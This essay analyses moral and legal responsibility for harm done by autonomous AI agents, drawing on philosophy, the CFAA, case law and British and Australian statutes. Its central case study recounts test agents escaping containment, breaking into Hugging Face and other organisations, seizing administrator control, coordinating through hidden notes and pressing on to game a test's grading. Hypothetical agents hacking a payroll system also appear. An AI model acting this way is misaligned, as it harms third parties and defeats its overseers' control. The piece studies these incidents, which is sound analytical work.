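The claim that makers lack foresight is the most vulnerable step in Matthias's argument. A company that cannot predict a particular act may still be able to predict that acts of that kind will happen. Matthias dismisses this objection in a footnote. He writes that knowing 97 per cent of lifts run within one per cent of their best performance is no guarantee against errors, and so does not help to settle who is responsible.

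But blame for taking a risk doesn't depend on knowing exactly how the harm will happen. The reckless customer at the rooftop restaurant can't say whom his glass will hit, or whether it will fall at all. If foreseeing the general danger is enough to make him blameworthy, it should be enough for a developer too.

Several critics therefore look for wrongdoing in the decision to release the machine. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a commander who knowingly deploys an unpredictable system can be culpable if it unlawfully kills civilians. They say the same of a car company's manager who puts a vehicle on the road knowing that nobody can adequately predict what it will do. Such people "could and should have known better". Santoni de Sio and Mecacci are less sure about the engineers, who have less say in such decisions. Even Matthias concedes, in another footnote, that a lift maker might be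 responsible for selling its lifts without proper warnings, but he regards this as a separate matter.

Blame for releasing a risky agent is partly separate from the harm the agent causes. Suppose that two developers release equally risky agents, and only one of the agents ever robs a payroll. If the wrong lies in the release, the two developers are equally guilty. Philosophers use the term "moral luck" for cases where blame depends on chance outcomes, and such differences are an accepted part of the law. For example, a drunk driver who kills a pedestrian usually faces a much longer sentence than one who gets home safely. The developer example suggests that blame for the release may be out of proportion to the harm, which is a weaker claim than that there is no blame at all.

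Danaher also argues that when a large team builds a robot, any blame that reaches its members is spread too thinly to match the gravity of what the robot did. Kiener (2025) describes the same situation as an abundance of responsibility, in which many people are responsible for the harm. Both allow that many people may each bear some responsibility, but they differ over whether that is enough. It may well be enough for someone who wants an explanation and an apology, but it probably isn't for someone who wants a prison sentence in proportion to the damage.

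Blaming every developer that releases an autonomous machine would go too far. Danaher objects that we don't treat the makers of other useful devices this way, and recklessness requires a risk to be unjustified as well as known. One of Matthias's examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. Its designers have set it to favour false alarms over missed tumours, because a missed tumour is worse. Some healthy patients will get a frightening diagnosis, but it is hard to see what the designers did wrong.

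Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a more general version of this defence by the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller. Bridges occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society accepts that nobody is culpable. Simpson and Müller would accept the same for AI if the risk of failure were as low as technology allows and the danger to each person were as small as possible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are tolerable, but they doubt that anyone yet knows which precautions are reasonable for AI. They also do not want engineers alone to decide this. They note that courts have become less willing to let doctors' opinions decide what counts as medical negligence, since a profession may be too easy on its own members.

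This seems to be the right conclusion. A culpability gap remains when a developer took reasonable precautions and something went wrong anyway, and how often that happens depends on what people already know. The first company whose agent broke into a stranger's server could say with some plausibility that it had not imagined such a thing, but the next company will find that much harder to say after the break-ins that several developers disclosed in 2026.

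### Companies, machines and group responsibility

The other way to fill the gap is to hold the machine responsible. The philosopher Christian List has argued that some AI systems resemble companies in the relevant respects. List and Philip Pettit had earlier argued that a company, despite lacking a human mind, can be responsible if it faces a choice that matters morally, can judge what is at stake, and controls what it chooses. An AI system that met the same conditions might also bear some moral and legal responsibility. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, counts this among the attempts to eliminate the gap.

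Sparrow would object that a machine that can't suffer can't be punished. A company can't suffer either, yet courts convict and fine companies. List's defenders can fairly ask why punishing a machine should require suffering when punishing a company doesn't. One answer is that a company, unlike an AI agent, consists of people who feel the effects of its punishment and can change what it does. Shareholders lose money, for example, and directors lose their jobs.

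Danaher's 2016 paper gives a reason to doubt that either kind of punishment satisfies people. After the 2008 financial crisis, many people were unhappy with fines on banks and wanted individual bankers to go to jail. If fining a bank seemed inadequate, deleting an AI agent will probably seem even less adequate.

List's approach may be more useful when applied to the developer than to the agent. A company can have a defective way of making decisions even if each employee acted reasonably given what they knew. On List and Pettit's view, the company itself may then be to blame, which would fill part of the culpability gap without assuming that software has a conscience.

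### Whether an unfilled gap is a problem

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard denies that the gap exists, and rejects both the pessimists who would halt the use of AI and the optimists who hope to bridge the gap. Danaher summarises his reasoning as a dilemma. If we can trace the harm to a human, that human is responsible and there is no gap. If we can't, and the machine can't properly be blamed either, then it was a mistake to demand that someone be blamed, and there is again no gap, just as there is none when an earthquake kills people.

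The second half of the dilemma is harder to accept. A firm whose payroll has vanished through a series of deliberate-looking steps is unlikely to think of the loss as an earthquake, and with some reason, because people built the agent and set it going. Tigard also regards responsibility as a flexible practice that can take in new kinds of entity, and suggests that some forms of it might suit some machines. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, think that the disagreement is largely an old one about the place of reactions such as resentment and gratitude in responsibility. Someone who believes that responsibility is a matter of control will find a gap wherever control is lacking, while someone who believes that it depends on which reactions make sense has more room to adapt.

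Peter Königs, in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), puts the burden of proof on pessimists to explain when gaps arise and why anyone should be troubled by them. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, reads Königs as granting that autonomous robots create gaps but holding that these need not be a problem, and calls this position incoherent. For Champagne, a responsibility gap that troubles no one makes no more sense than "calamities that happen but don't bother anyone". But if a gap is a problem by definition, Königs can reply that his cases are not gaps and still ask what harm they do.

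There are plausible objections to leaving a responsibility gap. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that people who can regularly escape blame have less reason to be careful, and that victims may go without compensation. These practical objections would be much weaker if a regulator could keep developers careful and an insurer could pay the victims. Sparrow's objection would still apply, since he thinks that killing people without anyone answering for it disrespects them whatever the consequences.

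By 2022 Danaher had come to think that some responsibility gaps are welcome. A doctor who can save only one of two patients fails the other whichever she chooses, and calculating how many years of life she saved may not make her feel any better. People in her position can persuade themselves that the choice was not really tragic, hand it to a colleague, or make it and live with the guilt. Handing it to a colleague only moves the guilt, but a machine might make the choice without suffering for it. Nobody would then be responsible in the usual way, but Danaher thinks the relief is sometimes worth that loss. He adds that some systems make the burden of choosing heavier.

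None of this helps with the payroll break-in, because the agent in version B did not have to choose between two terrible outcomes. It could have reported that the accounts department wasn't answering and left the user to telephone.

### Taking responsibility without being at fault

People often accept responsibility for things that were not their fault. Bernard Williams, a British philosopher, described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Nobody should punish him, but we would think less of him if he shrugged and said he had been driving carefully. We expect him to feel worse than a bystander, and perhaps to try to make amends.

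Matthias writes that the operator of an ordinary machine signals that she accepts responsibility for the results when she starts it up according to the manufacturer's specification. A developer could similarly promise in advance to explain, apologise for and repair whatever its agents do. OpenAI did some of this after the Medicare breach, when it apologised and offered to fund government work, neither of which required anyone to confess to a crime.

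Voluntarily taking responsibility closes some gaps better than others. A developer that does so can explain the harm and compensate the victims, but it can't make itself guilty by volunteering. If a chief executive offered to go to prison for a theft she could not have prevented, a fair court would refuse the offer.

Danaher considers a proposal that comes close to closing the gap. Under a doctrine of command responsibility, senior managers of a company that releases autonomous robots would answer for what the robots do, as officers answer for their troops. If the rule were public beforehand, managers would know the responsibility they were accepting and might install more safeguards. As a warning, Danaher cites General Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom the United States executed after the Second World War for atrocities by Japanese troops in the Philippines. Communications had broken down, and Yamashita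 allegedly did not know what the troops were doing. Many people have thought the verdict unjust. A laxer rule that held managers responsible only if they knew what their robots were doing would avoid the injustice but reopen the gap. Danaher also fears that a harsh rule would discourage useful robots and be hard to apply to a scattered network of programmers with no one in charge.

### The gap in versions B and C

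If the supplier's employee in version B had no warning that her agent might break in, she is about as blameworthy as the lorry driver. Sparrow's test would rule out blaming the agent. Whether anyone is to blame therefore depends on what the developer knew and did. If the developer's tests had shown the agent forcing its way past passwords whenever an errand stalled, and the developer released it without fixing this or telling anyone, somebody there is probably to blame. If the tests were thorough and found no such behaviour, and the agent had sensible limits, version B contains a real culpability gap.

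Version C looks more like the case Matthias had in mind, since the developer's agent acted on its own and there was no user, but the gap is probably smaller. The testers had told the agent to break into a company, so they could easily have imagined it breaking into the wrong one. They also chose which systems the agent could reach. Matthias excuses the makers of learning machines partly because society needs those machines and may have no safer alternative, but a test on a fictional company rarely needs access to real ones.

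Version C may still have no single culprit. One engineer set up the network, another wrote the test and a manager approved it, and each may have made a small mistake that would have been harmless without the others. Each would then deserve some blame, but only a little, as Danaher predicts. It may make more sense to blame the company for having no procedure that would have caught the mistakes, though this may not satisfy the payroll staff.

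### Moral gaps and legal gaps

Matthias treats moral and legal responsibility together and says he will separate them only where necessary. The payroll break-in requires separating them, because a legislature can decide who pays for a loss without first establishing who is guilty. For this reason, Danaher thinks gaps in compensation are fairly easy to fill. Besides strict liability, a legislature can use vicarious liability, which makes one party pay for what another did, or a public insurance fund, which can pay when there is no suitable defendant.

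Liability without fault is already familiar in law. Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025), in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, give the examples of parents who pay for damage by their children, employers for their employees and dog owners for their dogs. They also mention the principle that those who profit from an activity should bear some responsibility for its harms, which fits developers fairly well. A court applying rules like these could order the developer in version B to repay the firm even if no engineer had done anything wrong. The firm would be compensated, though the gap in moral responsibility would remain.

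The reverse can happen too. A manager might deserve blame for rushing an agent to market, while the firm loses its lawsuit because it cannot prove what he knew. Sometimes both kinds of responsibility are missing. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and is still running years after its owner's death, when it causes harm. Nobody is left to blame or sue, which is one reason some writers want to give such agents their own legal status.

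Legislatures have less freedom in criminal law. They could create a strict liability offence for harm by AI agents, but imprisoning a blameless person would close the legal gap by creating the scapegoat that Danaher fears. Custers and colleagues count it as a liability gap when the law holds the wrong person liable, such as the human who happened to be nearest the machine, so by their standard gaps may remain even if someone is always punished.

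Even a sensible rule about payment leaves gaps in some other kinds of responsibility. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against "legal solutionism", the belief that new liability rules are enough. The firm can be compensated without learning why the agent broke in, and without anyone being obliged to prevent another break-in. A rich enough developer may find it cheaper to cover an occasional payroll than to fix the agent.

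## Intent: computer break-ins that no human ordered

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The case is close to version C of the payroll break-in, because the developer was also the operator and there was no user. Nobody at OpenAI asked for the break-in, and nobody there noticed it for more than a week. American prosecutors usually charge hackers under the CFAA, which punishes people who intentionally get into computers they have no permission to use, but it is difficult to find a person at OpenAI who intended that.

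### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In the test, an agent has to exploit weaknesses in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop its public models from hacking, to measure the models' full ability, and had meant to keep the agents off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity in the incident to agents running on an unreleased research model, and a smaller part to another model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

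Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other during the incident were among those 198. Agents found a way onto the internet, looked for the answers there, and inferred that Hugging Face might have them. They broke in using login credentials exposed on the public internet and flaws in Hugging Face's systems. By 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, they had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained passwords and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

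Most of the agents already had the answers by then. They kept hacking because they had read online that the test also graded how an agent found its answer, and they tried to meet that requirement. OpenAI's version of the test had no such requirement, so the extra hacking did not improve their scores.

Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack run from end to end by an autonomous AI system. By then the company had reported the attack to law enforcement and had found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download, but it did not know which model was behind the attack. Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, adds that the agents reached five customer datasets, which appeared to be related to the test. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents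 on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

The agents left a record of their reasoning because models like these write out their thoughts before they act. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and possibly outside the scope of the task, but that it might produce the solution. Another wrote that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. A third agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. If employees had written these notes, a prosecutor would use them as evidence of intent.

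### What OpenAI knew

There had been warning signs for weeks. The table, based on OpenAI's two accounts, shows what the agents did and what people at the company knew at the time.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Reached the internet during training runs and left notes for one another on a shared internal service | An internal team saw an agent doing both |
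| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the shared service during a hacking test | A monitoring tool raised an alarm, responders traced it to the test, and on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Responders found the takeover, shut the service down and made repairs, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Got back onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI reports no alarm in this period |
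| 19–20 July | Took administrator control of a research cluster at OpenAI | An alarm led to an investigation, which uncovered the attack on Hugging Face |

On this account, nobody at OpenAI knew about the break-in until at least eight days after the agents got into Hugging Face's production systems. But several people knew that test agents had got past their restrictions, and the company resumed the tests anyway after fixing the flaws it had found. The leaders who dealt with the July outage did not realise that agents had been communicating, although another team had seen it in May. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

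This account comes from the company under suspicion, which had good reason to present itself as surprised. But the account is still fairly damaging to the company, which would probably have left out the advice of 27 June if it had been trying only to protect itself.

### The other developers

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and on 30 July Anthropic announced that its models had broken into three organisations during security tests. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) recounts that some of the models had been told that everything around them was a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to real systems. By September the count had risen to four, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Tucker reports that Meta blamed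 a "misconfiguration" after its model got onto the internet during a test and hacked another company. Google made a similar disclosure in September.

Anthropic's models had been given a reason to think their target was fictional, whereas some of OpenAI's agents wrote that theirs was real. If the agents were people, that difference might decide who went to prison. Under current law it doesn't change the agents' legal position, and it helps a prosecutor only if a human also knew the target was real.

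### The elements of the offence

The most relevant part of the CFAA applies to any person or company that "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization", or goes beyond the access it has, and so obtains information from a "protected computer". Under the U.S. Code, a protected computer includes any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, which covers almost anything connected to the internet. The agents obtained information from Hugging Face, so a case against OpenAI would depend on whether OpenAI accessed the computers, whether it had permission, and whether it acted intentionally.

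#### Access

On 4 August 2026, two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, the Ninth Circuit ruled in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, becoming the first federal appeals court to decide who counts as accessing a computer when an AI agent connects to it. The Ninth Circuit covers California, where OpenAI is based. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional assistant that can buy things for users. Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome in its store. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon block it, and Amazon sued. In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of the store, and Perplexity appealed.

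Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains why the appeals court lifted the order. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer. The court read "whoever" to mean a person and treated the assistant, "however advanced", as a tool. It then looked at how the product worked to decide whether the user or Perplexity was accessing Amazon. The assistant sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, but only the browser on the user's own computer communicates with Amazon. The court concluded that the user accesses Amazon with the assistant's help and that Perplexity does not access it.

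Amazon had relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision in which the same court held a rival social network liable for continuing to use Facebook's computers after Facebook withdrew permission. The judges replied that in that case the court had only assumed that the rival accessed Facebook's computers, and had focused on whether it had permission. They also invoked the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. They feared that Amazon's reading could make people criminals for using an AI browser.

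The court kept its decision narrow, writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). It left open whether, on different facts, a company's control over an agent could amount to entering someone else's computer. The Software & Information Industry Association supported Amazon's request for a rehearing and complained of "profound uncertainty" about when an operator answers for what its agent does, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The court refused the rehearing on 10 September, according to the trade site Everything-PR.

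The ruling doesn't help OpenAI much, though some people took it as good news for AI developers generally. If an agent is only a tool, someone was using it at Hugging Face, and no customer was involved. The agents worked from OpenAI's systems, on a task OpenAI had set. Ropes & Gray warn that the result may be different if an agent is designed to contact a third party's servers directly, with no user in between.

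The ruling helps the developer more in version B. If the supplier's agent runs in the browser on the user's laptop, then on the court's reasoning the user, not the developer, accessed the firm's payroll system. If the same agent ran on the developer's servers, the ruling would not settle who accessed the system. It seems odd for responsibility to depend on which computer runs the software, particularly since the developer chooses. Eric Goldman, a law professor whose comments accompany McCarthy's article, asks what the ruling means for users if the company that built the tool is not liable.

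Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, proposes asking instead whose task the agent was carrying out. An agent working on a user's task would count as her instrument wherever it ran, and the developer would share whatever permission she had. If the developer used the session for its own purposes, the developer would be the one accessing the computer. Under this approach too, OpenAI accessed Hugging Face, because the tests served only OpenAI's purposes. The result is less comfortable in version B, where the user would be the one who accessed the payroll system, because the agent was still trying to collect her invoice. She had no permission to enter the system, so the developer had none to share, and only her lack of intent would protect her from liability.

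#### Authorisation

The lack of permission is the easiest element to prove. American courts have narrowed the definition of unauthorised access in recent years. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, for example, the Ninth Circuit held that collecting publicly available data is not access without authorisation. That would protect an agent that only read Hugging Face's public pages, but not one that took private code from production servers. Finding somebody's password on the internet also does not give permission to use it.

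OpenAI might instead appeal to the exception for security research. Under the Justice Department's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* policy, federal prosecutors should decline a case if the defendant was doing, and meant to do, "good-faith security research". OpenAI was doing research on security, but the policy defines the term as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. The agents got into Hugging Face to cheat on a test, and any flaws they found were a means to that end, so it is hard to argue that the exception applies.

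#### Intent

The CFAA originally punished "knowing" access, but in 1986 Congress changed the word to "intentionally" in its provision on obtaining information. The Senate Judiciary Committee explained that it did not want to punish "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access, such as when someone stumbles into another person's files. Orin Kerr, a computer crime specialist, notes that most laws against unauthorised access require the defendant to know about both the access and the lack of permission.

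In practice, Justice Department policy bars prosecutors from bringing a charge unless the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Prosecutors can prove that knowledge from technical barriers the defendant must have noticed, a warning the defendant received, or the defendant's own words and behaviour. The policy is only internal guidance, so the department could change it, and a defendant cannot enforce it in court.

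At Hugging Face, the agents noticed the barriers, and their words indicate that they knew they had no permission. But the agents are not the defendant, and as far as is known, no human at OpenAI was aware between 10 and 13 July that anyone was inside Hugging Face's systems, so no human there could have known that the access was unauthorised.

The earlier warnings show only knowledge of a risk that agents in these tests could get past their restrictions. A jury might find that whoever let the tests continue in June was reckless, if that person understood what the agents could do once they were out. But recklessness is not enough for this offence. The CFAA has a separate offence of recklessly causing damage, but it applies only to a person who has already accessed the computer intentionally.

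Hugging Face would face the same obstacle if it sued under the CFAA. The statute lets victims claim compensation when their losses reach $5,000 in a year, and the cost of investigating and repairing an intrusion counts towards the total. But victims can sue only someone who violated the statute, so they too must prove intent, though to the lower civil standard. The statute also rules out claims for negligent software design, and a victim complaining of careless testing has to sue under some other law.

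### The Morris worm

The best-known precedent for punishing someone whose program got out of their control is one of the oldest CFAA cases. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, on the early internet to show how weak network security was. To avoid drawing attention, he designed the worm to check whether a computer already had a copy. An administrator could have kept the worm out by faking the answer, so Morris had it copy itself one time in seven even when the answer was yes. He badly underestimated how often the worm would make this check, so it copied itself far more than he expected. Computers at universities, military sites and medical research centres crashed, and dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000.

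Morris had not meant to crash anything. When he saw what was happening, he and a friend sent anonymous instructions for stopping the worm, but the network was too clogged to deliver them in time. A jury convicted him, and the judge gave him three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. He argued on appeal that the government should have had to prove that he intended the damage. The Second Circuit rejected this argument in *United States v. Morris* (1991), holding that the word "intentionally" applied to gaining access and not to the harm that followed.

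Morris intended his worm to enter other people's computers, so his case does not establish that people who release dangerous software answer for whatever it does. He built the worm to spread to machines on which he had no account and to guess passwords to get in, though he did not intend the damage it caused. OpenAI did not intend even the access, since it had built an environment to contain its agents. The flaws in that environment are poor evidence that the company wanted them to get out. The court in *Morris* also cited the Senate committee's remark about careless access, which OpenAI's lawyers could quote in its defense.

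The case does carry over in one way. Morris never chose the individual computers his worm entered and could not control where it went after he released it, but nobody thought this made the break-ins any less his. So a developer cannot escape the CFAA merely because its agent picked the victim and worked out the method without help. Someone who tells an agent to break into as many companies as it can is in the same position as Morris.

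A prosecutor could try to bring OpenAI closer to Morris by pointing out that it had told its agents to hack. OpenAI (2026), in its first statement about the incident, acknowledged that the test "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation". Criminal law sometimes transfers intent from one victim to another, so a man who shoots at his enemy and kills a bystander is still a murderer. But that man's original aim was criminal, whereas OpenAI was aiming at practice software on its own systems, which it had a right to attack. Its position is closer to that of a man who misses the target at a shooting range and hits somebody outside. He did not intend to shoot anyone, though he may still be guilty of some offence, especially if he knew the wall behind the target had holes.

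### The dispute over charges

Former Justice Department lawyers mostly doubt that the CFAA fits these break-ins. Leonard Bailey, who used to head the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer crime section, told Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today". Kiran Raj, a former senior official at the department, told Tucker that it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say that any of these companies had tried to break into computers. He added that even if an agent could be said to intend something, attributing that intention to the company would be hard.

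Michael Zweiback, a former federal prosecutor in Los Angeles, is less sure that the companies are safe from prosecution. He thinks the department has statutes it could use against a company that tested its agents recklessly, and that if an escaped agent did substantial damage, prosecutors would have to consider making an example of the developer. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compares such a developer to a tiger's owner who leaves the cage unlocked. The owner didn't intend what the tiger did but knew what it could do. This is a good argument for holding the developer responsible on grounds of recklessness or strict liability, but the CFAA's main offence requires intent.

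Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, argues that repeated break-ins by AI agents can establish knowledge. The first company whose agent hacked a stranger could say it had not known this was possible. After a second, third and fourth case, he says, no company can say that, and another break-in would be "at a minimum knowing". He accepts that applying the CFAA would still be complicated.

The argument is weaker for the 2026 incidents than it first appears, because the companies had not yet learned from the earlier incidents when the later ones happened. The Medicare breach happened in June, before OpenAI had disclosed anything, and Anthropic discovered its first three cases by looking through old records. OpenAI's history of agents escaping from tests is better evidence against the company, since some of its staff knew about those escapes in June. For tests that developers have run since August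 2026, Kajunju is clearly right that ignorance is no longer a plausible excuse.

Developers now know that agents sometimes break into computers without being told to. But knowing that something can happen is different from knowing that it is happening or is practically certain to happen. Kajunju's best reply would be that scale can make a break-in practically certain. If one test in a million ends in a break-in, a developer that runs a billion tests should expect about a thousand. It can be practically certain of at least one, which looks a lot like knowledge, even though it has no idea which test will cause it or who the victim will be.

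But a national railway can be just as certain that its trains will kill somebody over the next fifty years, and nobody thinks its managers are knowingly killing people. We judge them by whether they have taken proper precautions and whether running the trains is worth the remaining risk. These questions decide recklessness and negligence, so the argument from large numbers also becomes an argument about recklessness or negligence. The developer may have taken an unjustified risk, because a hacking test does not need a route to the internet in the way that a railway needs moving trains. Even if a court accepted that the developer had knowledge, that would not establish intent, because Congress chose the word "intentionally" after deciding that "knowingly" covered too much.

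A company can also face liability for deliberately avoiding knowledge of what its agents do. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court treated "willful blindness" as equivalent to knowledge when a defendant believes that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it. A developer that switched off its monitoring after the summer of 2026 to avoid learning what its agents were doing would take a serious legal risk. There is no evidence that OpenAI did anything like this. Its monitoring was poor, but it searched for earlier break-ins and published what it found.

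At a Senate hearing at the end of September, Paul Ohm said that if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the long reports on the OpenAI incident, the result would read like "a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt". He is right, and the agents' notes about unauthorised access are the most incriminating part. But the substitution adds a human being who knew what was going on and decided to continue, and the real case has no such person. Prosecutors could treat an employee as the offender and then ask whether the company should share the blame under the rules for attributing criminal intent to companies, but when an agent does the same things, they have no offender to start from.

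Ohm's comparison therefore works better as a criticism of the law than as a description of it. If the victim, the conduct and the profits are the same, it is fair to ask why a company should be better off because it replaced an employee with software. Some members of Congress want to amend the CFAA for this reason. Bailey doubts that an amendment would help, partly because laws like the CFAA are supposed to apply the same way to any technology.

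### Inquiries so far

The federal government has shown little interest in prosecuting. Kash Patel's remarks to Congress suggest that the FBI will concentrate on models built to commit crimes, which would exclude all four developers. Tucker reports that Todd Blanche, the attorney general, has promised to investigate anyone connected with AI who breaks the criminal law, but does not plan for the Justice Department to regulate the technology. That promise commits him to very little, since whether anyone broke the criminal law is in dispute. Lawyers were still discussing charges hypothetically in early October. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has opened a congressional investigation.

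Politics may also matter. Techdirt quotes the news site TechCrunch, which suggested that the department might be keener to prosecute if the agents had belonged to a Chinese company or attacked critical infrastructure. Either fact would affect how hard prosecutors looked for evidence of intent, without changing what anyone at the developer had intended.

Some states have been more aggressive. At the beginning of August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and colleagues from 14 other states wrote to OpenAI, complaining that it had "failed to confirm" that its supposedly isolated test environment was isolated. Alabama's attorney general has also subpoenaed the company, according to PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*. The letter's complaint is carelessness, but the states also told OpenAI to preserve its records of earlier intrusions and of any case in which a model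 left notes for future versions of itself, according to Fox Business's *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. Those records are a sensible place to look. An email from June in which somebody predicted that the agents would attack an outside company, and somebody else told them to carry on, would change the case considerably. It would most likely prove recklessness, but a prosecutor would still need a statute for which recklessness is enough.

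### British and Australian law

A British prosecutor would have much the same problem. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows that it is. The intent need not be directed at any particular computer, so a developer who tells an agent to hack something could have it without choosing the target. But the intended access must itself be unauthorised, and a tester who sends an agent against the company's own practice systems intends access that the company has authorised. More serious offences in the Act cover people who are reckless about impairing a computer or causing serious damage. These also require the person to know that the act was unauthorised, so someone who was reckless about the consequences but did not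 know of the break-in would not be guilty.

Australia's Criminal Code makes it easier to connect a developer with what its agent did. A person "causes" unauthorised access if their conduct substantially contributes to it, and setting an agent running might well do that, so it matters less whether the agent or the company accessed the computer. But the basic offence, in section 478.1, applies only if the person intended to cause the access and knew that it was unauthorised. A prosecutor would also have to show that the files were protected by an access control system. For the more serious offence of modifying data without permission, recklessness about the resulting impairment is enough, but the person must still have known that the modification was unauthorised. The Australian government has not explained why it could not say whether the Medicare breach was a crime, but the knowledge requirement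 is probably a large part of the reason.

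## Causation: who is treated as the cause of the harm

A firm that sues over an emptied payroll account must prove that the defendant caused its loss, but not that anybody knew about the break-in. If a thief used an AI system to break in, the developer can argue that the thief caused the loss and that the developer's own mistakes only gave him an opportunity. The developer cannot make that argument if the system broke in without anybody ordering it to.

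### But-for cause and proximate cause

A claimant in a negligence case starts by showing that the defendant's carelessness was a but-for cause of the harm, meaning that the harm would not have happened without it. If a speeding driver hits a child who runs into the road, the court will consider whether he would also have hit her at the legal speed. He would have missed her by staying at home, but that doesn't help the claimant, because going out wasn't careless.

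This test counts too many things as causes, since even the thief's parents are but-for causes of the theft. Courts therefore also require proximate cause, a connection close enough that it is fair to make the defendant pay. The American Law Institute's current restatement of tort law limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. For example, handing a child a loaded gun is careless because she might shoot someone. If she instead drops it on her toe and breaks the toe, the carelessness is not a proximate cause of the injury, because an unloaded gun would have broken it too.

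A third party's deliberate crime is the traditional example of an event that breaks the chain of causation. In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & Railroad* (1910), a tank car had derailed in Louisville and spilled petrol into the street, and a man named Duerr ignited it with a match. Witnesses disagreed about whether he had been lighting a cigar or starting a fire on purpose. Kentucky's highest court held that the railway might be liable for the explosion if Duerr had been careless, but not if he had been malicious, because a railway did not have to anticipate arson. The railway's liability therefore depended on Duerr's intent, even though the physical events were the same either way.

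Most courts would now add that a crime does not break the chain of causation if the defendant should have foreseen it, especially if the danger of such a crime was the reason for taking care. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), a federal appeals court in Washington held a landlord responsible after an intruder attacked a tenant in a hallway. Crime in the building had been rising while the landlord let security lapse. Similarly, a careless locksmith can't escape liability by pointing out that a burglar came through the door, since locks are meant to keep burglars out.

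### When a thief shields the developer

In version A of the payroll break-in, the firm may want to sue the developer because the thief has vanished or spent the money. It would have to name a precaution that the developer carelessly left out and show that it would have stopped the thief. That can be difficult, since a determined thief might have jailbroken the agent or used another company's model. The developer would then argue that the theft was the thief's own free choice, like arson in Louisville.

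The firm's best reply is that theft is a foreseeable use of a capable agent. Developers train their models to refuse hacking requests and ban customers who make them, which shows that they expect such requests. The thief's guilt would therefore do little to protect a developer that knew its agent would steal a payroll for anyone who asked. But a court is unlikely to hold a developer with good safeguards liable for one customer's theft, just as it wouldn't hold a shop liable for selling a crowbar to a burglar the staff had no reason to suspect.

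In version B, nobody between the developer and the firm has committed a crime. The user may have been careless in not watching the agent, but another person's ordinary carelessness rarely breaks the chain of causation, and a court would more often divide the damages between her and the developer. Something like version B has apparently already happened. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped another customer.

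The developer might argue that the agent broke the chain by choosing to break in. But the rule about deliberate crimes is tolerable partly because the victim can still sue the criminal. Nobody can sue an agent, so if its choice broke the chain, the victim would bear the loss. The argument also fits badly with *Amazon v. Perplexity*, in which the Ninth Circuit treated an AI assistant as a tool.

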